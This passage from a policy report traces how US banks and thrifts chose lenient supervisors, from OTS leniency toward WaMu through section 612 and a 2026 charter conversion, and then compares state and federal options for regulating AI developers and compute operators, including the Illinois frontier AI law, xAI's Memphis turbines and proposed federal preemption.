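- At one thrift in the southeast, the senior deputy director in Washington ordered the backdating himself, after the regional director had warned that no promise to pay existed.
- At another, examiners objected beforehand, but the OTS let the entry stand when the thrift went ahead anyway.
- At two more, the OTS found out afterwards and required no correction, though in one case its deadline for amending reports had already passed.
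- At the last, it made the thrift reverse the entry.

These records show that officials at two levels of the agency helped weak thrifts look stronger, but not why they did so. The thrift in the first case was already above 10 percent, and the backdating helped it toward a higher target that the OTS had set.

### Would another supervisor have done better?

Thrifts had to hold mortgages, so a collapse in house prices would have hurt them no matter who supervised them. Comparing the share of home loans that went bad partly corrects for this, because a lender with many mortgages doesn't necessarily have a higher share of bad ones. At the end of September 2008, that share was more than four times as high at federal thrifts as at state thrifts, according to FDIC data that the Center for Responsible Lending cites. It was twice as high at national banks as at state banks.

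That comparison does not account for where the houses were, and WaMu's loans were concentrated in California and Florida. Those loans had passed to JPMorgan Chase, a national bank, five days before the date of the figures, so the figures probably count them as national bank loans rather than thrift loans. State thrifts and banks pay fees to their supervisors too, so fee funding alone cannot explain why their loans did better. One difference is that state institutions also have a second supervisor, which many of them do not pay.

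The OCC was slow as well. It had spotted most of the problems at ANB Financial by 2005 but took no forceful action until 2007, and the bank failed the next year. High-priced subprime loans made up more than 62 percent of the home purchase loans that National City, a national bank, and a subsidiary made in 2006, and the bank later had to sell itself to PNC. The OCC's charter could also shelter a firm from a state investigation. West Virginia's attorney general had spent years investigating Capital One's credit cards when the company took a national charter in 2008. A federal judge ruled that the OCC's regulations required the attorney general to stop, and wrote that Capital One's conversion had "hijacked" the investigation.

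The OTS's troubles began before the housing crash. Inspectors general had criticized it for reacting too slowly to obvious problems at Superior Bank, which failed in 2001, and NetBank, which failed in 2007.

WaMu was already a federal thrift when the OTS began giving it the run of 2 ratings in 2003, and it was not charter shopping on the eve of the crisis. The closest it came to a change of charter was in 2005, when its parent merged a smaller bank supervised by the FDIC into WaMu. The FDIC then stopped being a regular supervisor in the group, and its relations with the OTS worsened the following year. WaMu is evidence of how an agency treats a large firm it wants to keep. Levin (2010), in *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin*, called it a "case history", and the subcommittee chose it because it had failed. Nobody has investigated the OTS's surviving thrifts in the same detail.

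### What changed when stricter supervisors took over

Congress abolished the OTS in the Dodd-Frank Act, and in July 2011 its thrifts passed to the OCC and the FDIC. The transfer gave economists a better test of supervision than a set of failures, because it covered about a tenth of all American banks and thrifts, whatever their condition, and the firms did not choose it. Granja and Leuz (2017) used it in *The Death of a Regulator* to study how stricter supervision affects banks. Hardly any thrifts changed charter around the transfer, so the study's results do not have the selection problem that Rezende's had.

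They first checked that supervision had become stricter. Former OTS banks became more likely to recognize losses on their loans. Their written agreements with the new supervisors more often required better risk ratings, closer checks on collateral and borrowers, and reviews of whether senior managers were qualified. More directors and executives left. The banks that Agarwal and colleagues studied had reacted similarly to federal examiners, but the thrifts' change of supervisor was permanent.

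Stricter supervision might be expected to reduce lending, since a bank that admits losses has less capital to lend against. Granja and Leuz tested this with records of new small-business loans, which banks report for each county and year. In outline, they treated a bank's lending in a county as a sum:

lending = (the bank's usual level in that county) + (the level for all banks in that county that year) + *β* if it is a former OTS bank after the transfer + chance

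Suppose a former OTS bank's lending in a county rose by 15 percent after 2011 while other banks there raised theirs by 5 percent. Comparing them would put the effect of the change of supervisor at about 10 points, because a stronger local economy should have helped all the banks. Granja and Leuz found an average increase of roughly 10 percent.

Thrifts with above-average capital before the transfer lent more to small businesses afterward, while those with below-average capital lent less, as one would expect if recognizing losses had left them short of capital. The increases were also larger at thrifts that replaced executive directors, had more board turnover, or adopted formal risk models. Granja and Leuz conclude that the new supervisors forced some thrifts to manage their lending better. Better management would matter most for small-business loans, which are hard to judge.

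Another explanation is that the OCC was used to commercial banks and so nudged thrifts away from mortgages. Granja and Leuz found some support for this. Small-business lending rose less where the local OCC office already supervised banks with many home loans and was presumably more comfortable with such loans. But controlling for changes in mortgage lending did not noticeably shrink the main result. Bad loans did not increase, which suggests that thrifts were not taking more risk to cover the cost of compliance.

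Because the data do not identify individual borrowers, Granja and Leuz could not rule out that demand changed differently for thrifts' customers than for other banks' customers in the same county. Comparing thrifts with other banks accounts for a general toughening of supervision after the crisis, but not for extra suspicion of institutions that had just come from a disgraced agency. The study measures how lenient the OTS was but does not show whether fees caused that leniency.

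Scott expected managers to choose the supervision that made their bank most valuable. That argument is weaker because many well-capitalized thrifts had stayed with the OTS and lent more once they lost it. The managers may still have been right to stay, since more lending does not always mean more profit. But the gains were concentrated where directors and executives had left, which suggests that a lenient supervisor had suited some of them better than it suited their banks.

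## What did lawmakers change, and did it stop the shopping?

Congress abolished the OTS, the supervisor Countrywide had chosen, but left banks free to choose among the remaining supervisors. Since 1989, Congress and the agencies have tried to keep that freedom while blocking the ways firms abused it. Most of the remedies followed a particular scandal and tend to address it better than later ones.

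### The 1991 limits on states and supervisors

At the start of 1983, California let its state-chartered thrifts invest their deposits in almost any kind of business, hoping to win back the many thrifts that had switched to federal charters. The state bore little of the cost when these investments failed, because a federal fund insured the deposits.

Congress closed this route for thrifts in 1989 and for banks in the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act of 1991. Since December 1992, an insured state bank has been able to do for its own account only what a national bank may do. The FDIC can allow more if the bank has enough capital and the activity poses no significant risk to the insurance fund. A state can still offer wider powers, but its banks can use them only with the consent of the agency that would have to pay depositors if the bank failed. The limit does not bind the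 OCC, which can widen the powers of national banks. State wild card laws then give state banks the same powers.

The 1991 act also dealt with supervisors who are lenient with the banks they already have, by giving the FDIC the back-up enforcement power that it never used against Washington Mutual. In July 2010 the agencies replaced the 2002 agreement that had kept FDIC examiners out of Washington Mutual with one that gave them easier access to the largest and weakest banks. The Dodd-Frank Act then gave the OTS director's seat on the FDIC's board to the head of the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The Comptroller kept his seat, so the FDIC still needs the approval of a board that includes one of the supervisors it might overrule.

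Congress also required every supervisor to take set steps as a bank's capital fell. The last step is closure, usually within 90 days of the bank's tangible equity dropping to 2 percent of its assets. The rule limits how long a lenient supervisor can wait, but it relies on the capital a bank reports, and the OTS allowed IndyMac to report more capital than it had.

### BCCI, a bank without a home supervisor

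Supervisors in several countries closed the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) on July 5, 1991. The bank had offices in about 70 countries, claimed some $20 billion in assets, and had used fraud to hide huge losses for years.

Agha Hasan Abedi, a Pakistani banker, founded BCCI in 1972. Its Luxembourg holding company owned two main banks, one licensed in Luxembourg and the other in the Cayman Islands, but its managers ran the business from London. Luxembourg's officials were responsible for a bank that did almost all its business elsewhere. The Bank of England watched the London branches but treated Luxembourg as the supervisor of the bank they belonged to. Until 1987 the two banks also had different auditors, so no outsider saw all the accounts. The fraud was well established by the time several supervisors formed a joint group in the late 1980s.

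BCCI also secretly controlled First American Bankshares, a large banking company in Washington, D.C., through investors who held the shares in their own names. The Federal Reserve had approved their purchase in 1981 after being assured that BCCI would not control the company.

Until 1991 a foreign bank could open an American branch with a licence from a state or the OCC. The Foreign Bank Supervision Enhancement Act, passed as part of the 1991 law, also required the Federal Reserve's approval. The Federal Reserve generally has to find that the authorities in the bank's home country exercise "comprehensive supervision or regulation on a consolidated basis", meaning that they supervise the whole group. In 1996 Congress relaxed the test to allow banks whose home authorities are still working toward such supervision. The Federal Reserve can also order a foreign bank to close a state-licensed branch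 if supervision at home falls short.

This approach is nearly the reverse of the *Marquette* rule, which lets a national bank based in a lax state charge that state's interest rates nationwide. Under the 1991 act, a foreign bank may still choose a lax home country, but it risks losing access to American customers. The United States can deny that access without persuading Luxembourg or the Cayman Islands to change anything. But a test for opening branches would not have exposed BCCI's control of First American, whose nominal owners were private investors.

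### The 2009 statement

The 1991 remedies did little about banks that changed charters to escape a supervisor. In July 2009, a month before Colonial Bank failed, the federal agencies and the state supervisors issued a joint statement through the FFIEC (2009) on charter conversions. They agreed that a bank should change charters only for "legitimate business and strategic reasons", and that supervisors should not consider a request while a serious enforcement action was pending.

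The statement also said that the old supervisor should give the new one a summary of its work, including any downgrades and enforcement actions it is planning. If the bank is rated 3 or worse, or its supervisor proposes such a rating, the new chartering authority should also consult the FDIC, as insurer, and the Federal Reserve, as supervisor of the parent company. Existing ratings and corrective programs should stay in place, and the new supervisor should reconsider a planned downgrade only after examining the bank on site.

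All of this is guidance, and nearly every instruction uses the word "should". The agencies said in 2012 that the statement remained in effect. The FDIC announced the statement in a letter that it has since marked inactive, though that may be only an administrative change.

### Section 612

Congress wrote part of the 2009 statement into law in section 612 of the Dodd-Frank Act. A bank cannot convert between a state and a federal charter while it is under a cease-and-desist or other formal enforcement order. A memorandum of understanding about a "significant supervisory matter" also blocks conversion. A state bank that wants a national charter must also be free of any final enforcement action by a state attorney general.

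The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC's *Interagency Statement on Section 612 of the Dodd-Frank Act* (2012) explains how a bank can still get an exception:

1. The federal agency that would take over the bank sends the agency that issued the order a plan for fixing the problem.
2. The agency that issued the order has 30 days to object to the plan or to the conversion. If it objects, the bank cannot convert.
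3. The new agency agrees to carry out the plan.
4. If a state attorney general has taken final action against the bank, the new agency makes compliance with it a condition of approval.

The plan must list the requirements of the old order that the new agency will keep and explain why the agency is dropping any others. The agencies expected exceptions to be rare, and intended them for banks that had already dealt with most of the problems in the order or whose circumstances had changed substantially, for instance because of new owners. Lawyers advising banks also expected few exceptions, and Bank Director's *Is the Grass Greener?* warned that one was "unlikely to be granted in most circumstances".

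Before 2010, a bank's supervisor could object to the bank's switching to another agency but could not stop it. Section 612 gave the supervisor a veto, but only over banks it had already taken enforcement action against. If it only expects to issue an order soon, it must tell the new agency and share its files, but it cannot block the move. The section also does not apply when a state bank joins or leaves the Federal Reserve, as Colonial did in 1997.

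Applying the two rules to earlier conversions shows how much depends on timing:

| Conversion | 2009 statement | Section 612 |
|---|---|---|
| Colonial leaves the OCC in 2008, while the OCC is drafting an order | The new supervisors should have refused | No bar, but the OCC would have had to warn them |
| Vineyard joins the OCC in 2006, under a board resolution limiting its growth | The OCC should have learned of the resolution and kept it in place | No bar, since a board resolution is neither an order nor a memorandum |
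| Silverton joins the OCC in 2007, rated 2 | The OCC should have consulted the Federal Reserve | No bar |
| Capital One takes a national charter in 2008, during a state attorney general's investigation | Does not cover attorneys general | No bar, since the investigation had not led to a final action |

Section 612 would have stopped none of them. The 2009 statement would have done more, but the agencies can ignore or withdraw it without asking Congress. The law did matter for the many banks under orders after the crisis, which had to stay with their regulators. Supervisors could issue an order without worrying that the bank would leave the following month. The law also gives banks that expect an order a reason to leave early, so supervisors that want to keep their veto have a reason to act quickly.

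The end of the OTS closed a different route, which Countrywide and AIG had used. Federal thrift charters still exist, but the OCC issues them and the Federal Reserve supervises the parent companies, so owning a small thrift no longer gives a large group a supervisor of its own. The decline of the thrift industry had already weakened the case for a separate agency. The number of thrifts had fallen from 3,150 to about 700 in 25 years, according to Rehm's *Two-Decade Trend Squeezes Choice From Dual Banking System*.

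### United Texas Bank

The most disputed use of the exception, in 2026, involved United Texas Bank, a Dallas bank with about $1 billion in assets. In August 2024, the Federal Reserve and the Texas Department of Banking had issued a joint cease-and-desist order against it after their examiners found serious gaps in its board's oversight and in its controls against money laundering, especially for foreign banks and cryptocurrency firms.

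The bank applied for a national charter in November 2025 while still under the order. On May 15, 2026, the OCC approved the conversion on the condition that the bank accept a new OCC order. The Federal Reserve (2026) announced the same day that it did not object. American Banker's *Warren presses OCC to revoke United Texas Bank charter* (2026) reports that the bank became a national bank in June and that the OCC issued its order four days later. *Fed ends enforcement action against United Texas Bank* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve ended its own order in September. The bank remained under the OCC's order.

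Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr was the only board member to dissent. In *Statement on Conversion of United Texas Bank by Governor Michael S. Barr*, Barr (2026) wrote that agencies should rarely make exceptions without compelling reasons, and that the bank had offered none. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked the OCC in an August letter to revoke the charter. She wrote that the OCC's own approval showed that the bank's problems were unresolved (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

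Warren also said the OCC's order "appears to drop" separate requirements on corporate governance, including the qualifications of board members. If she is right, the bank gained something by moving, though most of the old order's requirements carried over, including those on board oversight, compliance staff, checks on customers and the monitoring of suspicious transactions.

United Texas Bank (2026) gave a different account, announcing that the bank had "addressed its current regulatory actions" and that the OCC would review the improvements later in the year. That would fit the agencies' first ground for an exception, but the OCC had not yet reviewed the improvements when it approved the conversion. Its notice of the new order, OCC (2026), still refers to deficiencies in the bank's controls.

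Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of exceptions. Warren wrote that the agencies had approved only a few since 2010, but her footnote cites the bank's press release, which claimed that few banks of any kind had converted since Dodd-Frank. (That is wrong, since dozens did.)

The agencies appear to have followed the statutory procedure, and the dispute is about whether they should have used their discretion. Fees do not explain the Federal Reserve's decision, because it does not charge state banks for examinations and lost no income when this one left. The veto in Section 612 depends on the agency losing a bank wanting its order enforced, so it adds little protection when the heads of the old and new agencies take the same relaxed view of the bank. This is only one case, and the bank's conduct under the OCC's order will show whether that view was reasonable.

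### Small banks kept leaving the OCC

Rehm counted nearly 300 national banks that switched to state charters between 2000 and 2011, roughly 25 a year, and 92 state banks that switched to national ones, roughly 8 a year. Mullin found that between the financial crisis and 2019, an average of 25 banks a year left for state charters and only two a year took national ones.

The two periods overlap by a few years, but the new rules did not noticeably slow departures from the OCC. There were also fewer national banks left to depart. The OCC supervised 1,349 banks in 2011, so 25 departures a year was a little under 2 percent of them, compared with 1.59 percent a year among the small banks in Rezende's study. The number of banks switching to the OCC fell sharply, probably in part because Dodd-Frank had narrowed preemption, which made a national charter less valuable.

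The banks that left were mostly small. Bank of Newman Grove, in Nebraska, had $36 million in assets when Rehm described its move. Its supervision fees fell from $30,000 a year at the OCC to about $10,000 after it switched to a state charter in 2005. If it earned 1 percent on its assets, the saving equaled more than 5 percent of its profit, a far bigger share than a bank with $700 million in assets would gain. Twenty other national banks in Nebraska followed it. The state's banking commissioner, John Munn, said he never approached national banks, but that bankers talked to one another.

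Munn also thought that the OCC expected small banks "to have all the same systems and controls in place" as much larger ones. Jeff Gerhart, who ran the Newman Grove bank, wanted examiners who understood his business and denied that he was seeking leniency. According to Bank Director, another reason to leave was that some of the OCC's consent orders after the crisis demanded much more capital than other supervisors required of similar state banks. A bank already under such an order could not switch charters, but other banks could read the published order and switch before their own examinations.

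None of this shows whether a typical switch in these years weakened supervision. Rezende's ratings data end in 2012, and almost none of the banks that converted afterwards had a formal order against them. Almost all of those that took state charters remained members of the Federal Reserve, which national banks must join, so state and Federal Reserve examiners replaced the OCC.

The result was a system divided by size. According to Rehm, national banks made up about a fifth of all banks in 2011 but held roughly 70 percent of bank assets. Fifth Third moved to a national charter in 2019, when most conversions were going the other way, but it fitted this pattern because it was a large bank operating in many states. Wayne Abernathy of the American Bankers Association told Rehm that the momentum between state and national charters changes direction every 10 or 20 years.

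### The federal charter regains its appeal

By 2026 the momentum may have been changing. No count of conversions for 2025 and 2026 is at hand to confirm it, but several banks moved toward the OCC or considered it:

- UBS Bank USA, the American bank of the Swiss group UBS, won approval in March 2026 to exchange its state charter for a national one. According to PYMNTS's *UBS Expands With New US National Bank Charter* (2026), it planned to add everyday banking for its wealthy clients.
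- Jeff Bank, which has ten branches in New York State, became a national bank on September 1.
- CBW Bank in Kansas applied in order to offer digital asset services, as Lucy (2026), in *CBW Bank applies to OCC for bank charter conversion*, reported.

In Jeffersonville Bancorp's *Jeff Bank to Convert to National Charter* (2026), Jeff Bank's president said he wanted to end the duplication of alternating state and FDIC examinations, and that he valued preemption because the bank's branches are close to Pennsylvania and New Jersey. After the conversion, he said in Jeffersonville Bancorp's *Jeff Bank Completes Requirements for Conversion to National Charter* (2026) that the OCC's oversight would be similar to what the bank was used to. If so, the bank was not seeking leniency. But it gave up its second examiner, and the study of alternating examinations suggests that a second examiner often catches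 problems the first one lets pass.

California is a clearer case of banks weighing how strict a supervisor will be. Kline (2026), in *Why some California-licensed banks may seek federal charters*, reported that some state banks were considering federal charters because of rising fees. Industry observers also mentioned fear of punitive action under the new state regulator, Rohit Chopra, a former head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Section 612 does not prevent a bank from leaving for that reason if it has no order against it.

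Some banks still switch from federal to state charters. In the summer of 2026 the Federal Reserve waived a filing requirement so that Rollstone Bank & Trust, a federal thrift in Massachusetts, could become a state savings bank.

The OCC also simplified its own procedures in March 2026, when it adopted *Community Bank Licensing Amendments* (2026). The rule streamlines applications for national banks and federal thrifts with less than $30 billion in assets. They must be well capitalized, and Mondaq's *OCC finalizes rule to streamline licensing for community banks* adds that they must not be under an order to improve their financial condition. PolicyRisk's *Faster Approvals for Community Banks Under New Rules* lists conversions among the filings that the rule speeds up. Since the rule covers institutions that already hold federal charters, it is unclear how much it helps a state bank that wants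 to become national. The rule does not change section 612, which only Congress can amend.

### New charters and bought charters

Section 612 and the 2009 statement govern moves between charters, so neither applies to a firm that has never been a bank. Warren counted at least nine national trust charters that the OCC had approved for cryptocurrency firms since December 2025, according to Traders Union's *Senate Banking Committee presses OCC over crypto trust charter approvals*. A trust bank holds and manages assets for customers but generally cannot take ordinary deposits. Warren argued that these firms planned to act much more like banks than trust companies.

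The OCC had issued a rule in February, the OCC's *National Bank Chartering* (2026), confirming that trust banks may also do business that does not involve acting as a trustee. The agency described this as a clarification of powers it had long had. Milhorn (2026), in *The national bank charter is under assault?*, saw an agency defending its charter aggressively and showing hostility to state regulation. (He heads CSBS, the state supervisors' association, which has opposed the OCC on such questions for years.)

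A firm can also buy a bank that already has the charter it wants. After the financial crisis the FDIC approved very few new banks for deposit insurance, so investors bought small rural banks and moved their headquarters to large cities. *Charter migration, the other way into banking* (McNulty, Jean and Anderson) describes this as quicker and more predictable than starting a bank, although the buyer inherits the old bank's problems and may need the Federal Reserve's approval.

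In August 2026 Warren objected to a purchase of this kind, the high-cost lender OppFi's planned purchase of BNC, a national bank. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Urges OCC, FDIC, Fed to Block a Predatory Lender* (2026), she argued that the charter would let OppFi avoid the interest-rate caps of 45 states. OppFi would be relying on the *Marquette* rule, which the Supreme Court said in 1978 that Congress could change. Congress has amended banking law many times since then but has left the rule in place.

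### A new dual licence for stablecoins

Congress has since created another choice between state and federal supervisors, this time with limits from the start. The GENIUS Act, which became law on July 18, 2025, lets nonbank issuers of stablecoins seek approval from the OCC or from a state. A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to redeem at a fixed value, usually one dollar. Under either supervisor, the issuer must back every coin with safe assets such as cash and short-term Treasury securities, and it cannot pay interest to holders. The act takes effect by January 2027 at the latest.

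Under the state option, a state's rules must be "substantially similar" to the federal ones, under principles that the Treasury sets. The state certifies that its rules meet this test and confirms it every year. A committee of the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve and the FDIC decides whether to accept the certification. The Comptroller, whose agency would be the states' main rival for these issuers, is not on the committee, although the OCC is part of the Treasury.

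The other limit is size. A state issuer with more than $10 billion of coins outstanding has 360 days to move to federal rules, which state and federal officials then enforce together. If it doesn't move, it must stop issuing new coins until it is back below the threshold, unless the federal regulator grants a waiver. So the largest issuers, whose departure would hurt a state agency's budget most, generally cannot stay under state supervision alone.

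Suppose an issuer has $9 billion of coins outstanding and is growing by $2 billion a year. A state that relaxed its supervision to attract this issuer would be its only supervisor for about six months, plus whatever part of the 360 days the transition took. The state would gain much less than the OTS did from Washington Mutual, which paid its fees year after year. For an issuer that expects to stay at $1 billion, the threshold changes nothing, and only the similarity test and federal emergency powers limit what the state can offer.

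In "unusual and exigent circumstances", the Federal Reserve or the OCC can use those emergency powers against a state issuer after giving the state 48 hours' notice, whereas the FDIC has to wait up to 60 days before overriding another bank supervisor. Foreign issuers face a test like the one that followed BCCI. They can generally sell to Americans only if the Treasury finds their home country's regulation comparable, and they must register with the OCC and keep enough reserves in the United States to pay American customers.

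The similarity test is easiest to apply to written rules, such as which assets count as reserves. Two states with identical rules could both pass and still differ in how often their examiners visit an issuer or how firmly they respond to a bad report. State and federal bank examiners have rated the same banks differently even though they use the same rating scale. The yearly certification would catch a state that rewrote its rules but would be much less likely to catch one that stopped enforcing them.

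## What choices among regulators do compute operators have inside the United States?

Unlike stablecoin issuers, compute operators cannot choose between a state and a federal licence, because no American law appears to require a licence to run a large AI computing facility. A city or county still decides whether a company may build on a site, an air-quality agency decides whether it may burn gas there, and a utility decides when it can connect to the grid and how much power it can draw. Any of them can delay a project for months or stop it. But these decisions concern land, air and electricity, whereas a compute licence would cover what the chips compute and for whom.

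The federal government came closest to licensing compute operators in October 2023, when President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to make companies report the location and total computing power of any computing cluster above a certain size. The order required only reporting, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

### State laws on AI developers

States have instead regulated the companies that train the most powerful models. In July 2026, Illinois became the third to do so, after California and New York, using much the same definitions and thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

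The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to anyone who trains, or starts to train, a frontier model, which it defines as a model trained using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Most of the duties fall on large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before, counting affiliates. From January 2027 a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. The statement identifies the company, its offices and its main owners. The company does not have to pass a test, so the requirement is closer to registration than to a bank charter.

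The law doesn't cover a compute operator that only rents out chips, even if a customer trains a frontier model on them, because the customer does the training. It would probably cover a company like xAI, which trains models in its own data centers, but as a developer. xAI would have the same duties if it rented all its chips.

The Illinois law is hard to avoid by moving because it applies to any developer that deploys a model in Illinois, wherever its offices or computers are. A Texas company can escape it only by keeping its models out of Illinois or persuading a court that the state has exceeded its authority. This is the opposite of the *Marquette* rule, under which a bank's home state sets the interest rate for customers everywhere. A lax state therefore has little to offer a developer, which may be partly why three large states have copied one another's rules instead of adopting weaker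 ones.

If Illinois licensed data centers, an operator could build across the border in Indiana and serve Illinois customers remotely. So operators could avoid a safety rule by choosing another state more easily if the rule applied to the facility than if it applied to the model.

The Illinois Act also contains a small federal option. The state's emergency management agency is to list any federal rules that are at least as strict as the state's on incident reporting and outside audits and that address catastrophic risk in an equivalent way. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rules instead. Unlike a bank that changes charters, the developer keeps its old supervisor, because breaking a listed federal rule also violates the Illinois Act. The option has little use until the federal government adopts a rule that qualifies.

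### How states compete for data centers

States do compete for data centers, mostly with tax breaks. More than 30 of them exempt data center equipment from sales tax. In a state that would otherwise charge 6 percent, an operator that buys $1 billion of chips saves $60 million, and it saves a similar amount each time it replaces them. The fee savings that led small banks to leave the OCC were tiny by comparison.

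An operator of that size choosing between states would care much more about how quickly it could get a licence than about the fee. If the chips are out of date after five years, each month they sit idle wastes about $17 million of their value. States that wanted to attract operators would therefore have more reason to speed up approval than to lower fees, and an agency can speed up approval by checking applications less thoroughly.

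Data centers also face political opposition. Counties and towns in several states have paused new projects, some opponents have tried to put the question on the ballot, and in 2026 legislators proposed statewide pauses. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a majority in NBC's exit poll for the November elections said AI and data centers had strongly influenced their vote. Democrats won control of Congress and took six governorships from Republicans, and many candidates had promised to act on data centers.

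Officials can gain votes by turning a data center away, which is evidence against a simple race to the bottom. But voters' complaints are mainly about electricity bills, water, noise and land. A county that refuses a data center for those reasons has not supervised what happens inside one, and the operator may build in the next county. Pauses on new data centers make the remaining sites more valuable, so they may strengthen the position of places that scrutinize projects less.

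### xAI's turbines at Memphis and Southaven

The case that looks most like an operator shopping between two states' regulators concerns air permits. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, opened a large data center in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024. The grid could not yet supply all the power xAI wanted, so the company made up the difference with gas turbines on trailers. This account of what followed is based on press reports and the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal group that represents opponents of the project. In the spring of 2025 the group counted 35 turbines in aerial photographs of the site, which had no air permit. The county health department, which issues those permits in Memphis, had taken the view that temporary turbines could run for up to 364 days without one. In July 2025 it gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines.

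That summer an xAI affiliate bought a former power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line, to help power a second data center in Memphis. Mississippi's regulator let turbines run there without a permit for up to a year, again because they were temporary.

The arrangement put the computers under Tennessee officials and their power supply under Mississippi officials, although people on both sides of the state line breathe much the same air. It is harder to show that xAI went to Mississippi for lighter rules. Both agencies read the exemption for temporary equipment generously, so Mississippi offered little that Memphis had not already allowed. An old power plant would also appeal to a company short of electricity. A refusal in Memphis followed by an approval in Southaven for the same equipment would be evidence of arbitrage, as would a company document comparing the two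 regulators, but the 2025 accounts contain neither.

Both agencies were also applying the same federal Clean Air Act, but its national minimum standard did not prevent a dispute over whether dozens of turbines needed a permit, because local officials decided what counted as temporary.

### The Heritage proposal for AI charters

An operator that wants a different state regulator today has to put something physical in another state, while a bank only has to change its charter. Hodges and Cochrane (2025), of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, proposed giving AI companies a choice like the one banks have. In *A Federalist Approach to AI Policy*, they suggested that Congress let both the states and the federal government issue "AI charters" to companies that develop or deploy models for consumers.

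A company could keep dealing with each state's laws or take a charter, which would give it some protection from civil lawsuits. In return, it would have to meet the issuer's standards on transparency, child safety, payment for content, care of data, ideological bias and alignment with users' values. States and federal agencies would compete by offering different standards. If xAI chartered its Grok model in Texas, California could not impose conflicting or stricter rules on the subjects the charter covered.

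Hodges and Cochrane anticipated the objection that states would compete by requiring less. Their one-sentence answer was that adding minimum federal protections "would prevent a race to the bottom" and keep the competition healthy. That claim depends almost entirely on what the minimum contains, which they did not specify. The single reserve requirement of 1980 ended competition between bank charters over reserves, but not over fees and legal powers. A federal minimum on child safety would likewise leave states free to compete by requiring less data protection.

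Because the charter is optional, a state that wants to attract operators has to offer them something better than the existing mix of state laws. It could offer lighter duties, or strict duties with generous protection from lawsuits, so competition among states would not have to lower standards. But that protection would disadvantage people who would otherwise have sued, most of whom would live outside the state that granted the charter.

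Hodges and Cochrane compared their charters to corporate law, under which a company can incorporate in Delaware and do business anywhere. Delaware's law governs a company's internal affairs, mainly dealings between managers and shareholders, and investors can take it into account before they buy. A Californian harmed by a chatbot has not agreed to Texas law in any comparable way. South Dakota's credit card law, whose cost fell mostly on people in other states, is a closer precedent.

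Even a well-chosen minimum needs somebody to enforce it. If Texas officials alone decided whether Grok met the federal standard, the standard's strength would depend largely on their willingness to rule against a company that could take its charter elsewhere. The claim about a race to the bottom is plausible for written rules that the federal minimum covers, as long as someone other than the chartering state checks compliance. Hodges and Cochrane may have intended such a check, but their short commentary does not include one.

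The proposal covers models, not data centers. Extending it to compute operators would remove the main practical limit on shopping for a regulator inside the United States, because an operator could change supervisors without moving its data centers.

### Who may regulate, Washington or the states?

Hodges and Cochrane were writing soon after the Senate voted 99 to 1, on July 1, 2025, to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The Trump administration then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 the President signed Executive Order 14365, which Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes. The order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving funds that a federal broadband program did not need for building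 networks.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law, as Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, pointed out. But pressure on states can work without legal force. Colorado replaced its AI law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department, and Butler's group complained that the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements", as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a frontier AI law, HB 286, that would have required safety plans and incident reports. The bill cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the state Senate after the White House wrote to the majority leader there that it was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White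 House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

Two states therefore ended up with weaker rules than they had planned, under pressure from the federal government and, in Colorado, from a company's lawsuit. This was not competition in laxity as Burns described it. Neither account gives any sign that a firm threatened to move.

Meanwhile, two members of Congress sought a compromise. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a House draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). That month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing a three-year freeze. In July the pair introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers who train models above the same 10²⁶ threshold that Illinois uses. Under section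 9, states and cities could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers over catastrophic risk from frontier models, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). The clause covers risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. States would keep their general laws, rules for companies that deploy or use AI, protections for minors and control over what they buy.

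That version would have ended developers' shopping among states on those three subjects. It would also have left the Commerce Department as the only body setting the standard, with no stricter state to fall back on if the department was lenient. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) partly makes up for this by letting state attorneys general sue developers who break the federal rules. But a state's lawsuit must wait if the federal Attorney General sues over the same violations, and it can resume only if the federal case ends without a binding decision on the merits. A lenient federal government could presumably end a state's lawsuit by bringing its own case and settling it cheaply.

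On November 19, after the elections, Trahan released an outline of a new version that would turn section 9 into a federal floor, so more protective state laws would survive. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that she may advance it without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. By the end of November her office had not released the full text.

A floor would protect the Illinois audits and might revive bills like Fiefia's. It would also require someone to decide whether a state law is "more protective", and Broadband Breakfast asked the two sides who that would be. The comparison will not always be obvious. For example, a state might require one audit a year by an auditor it appoints, while the federal law requires two by an auditor the company hires. The state's audits would be less frequent but more independent, and a developer would have good reason to argue that the federal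 rule displaces the state's.

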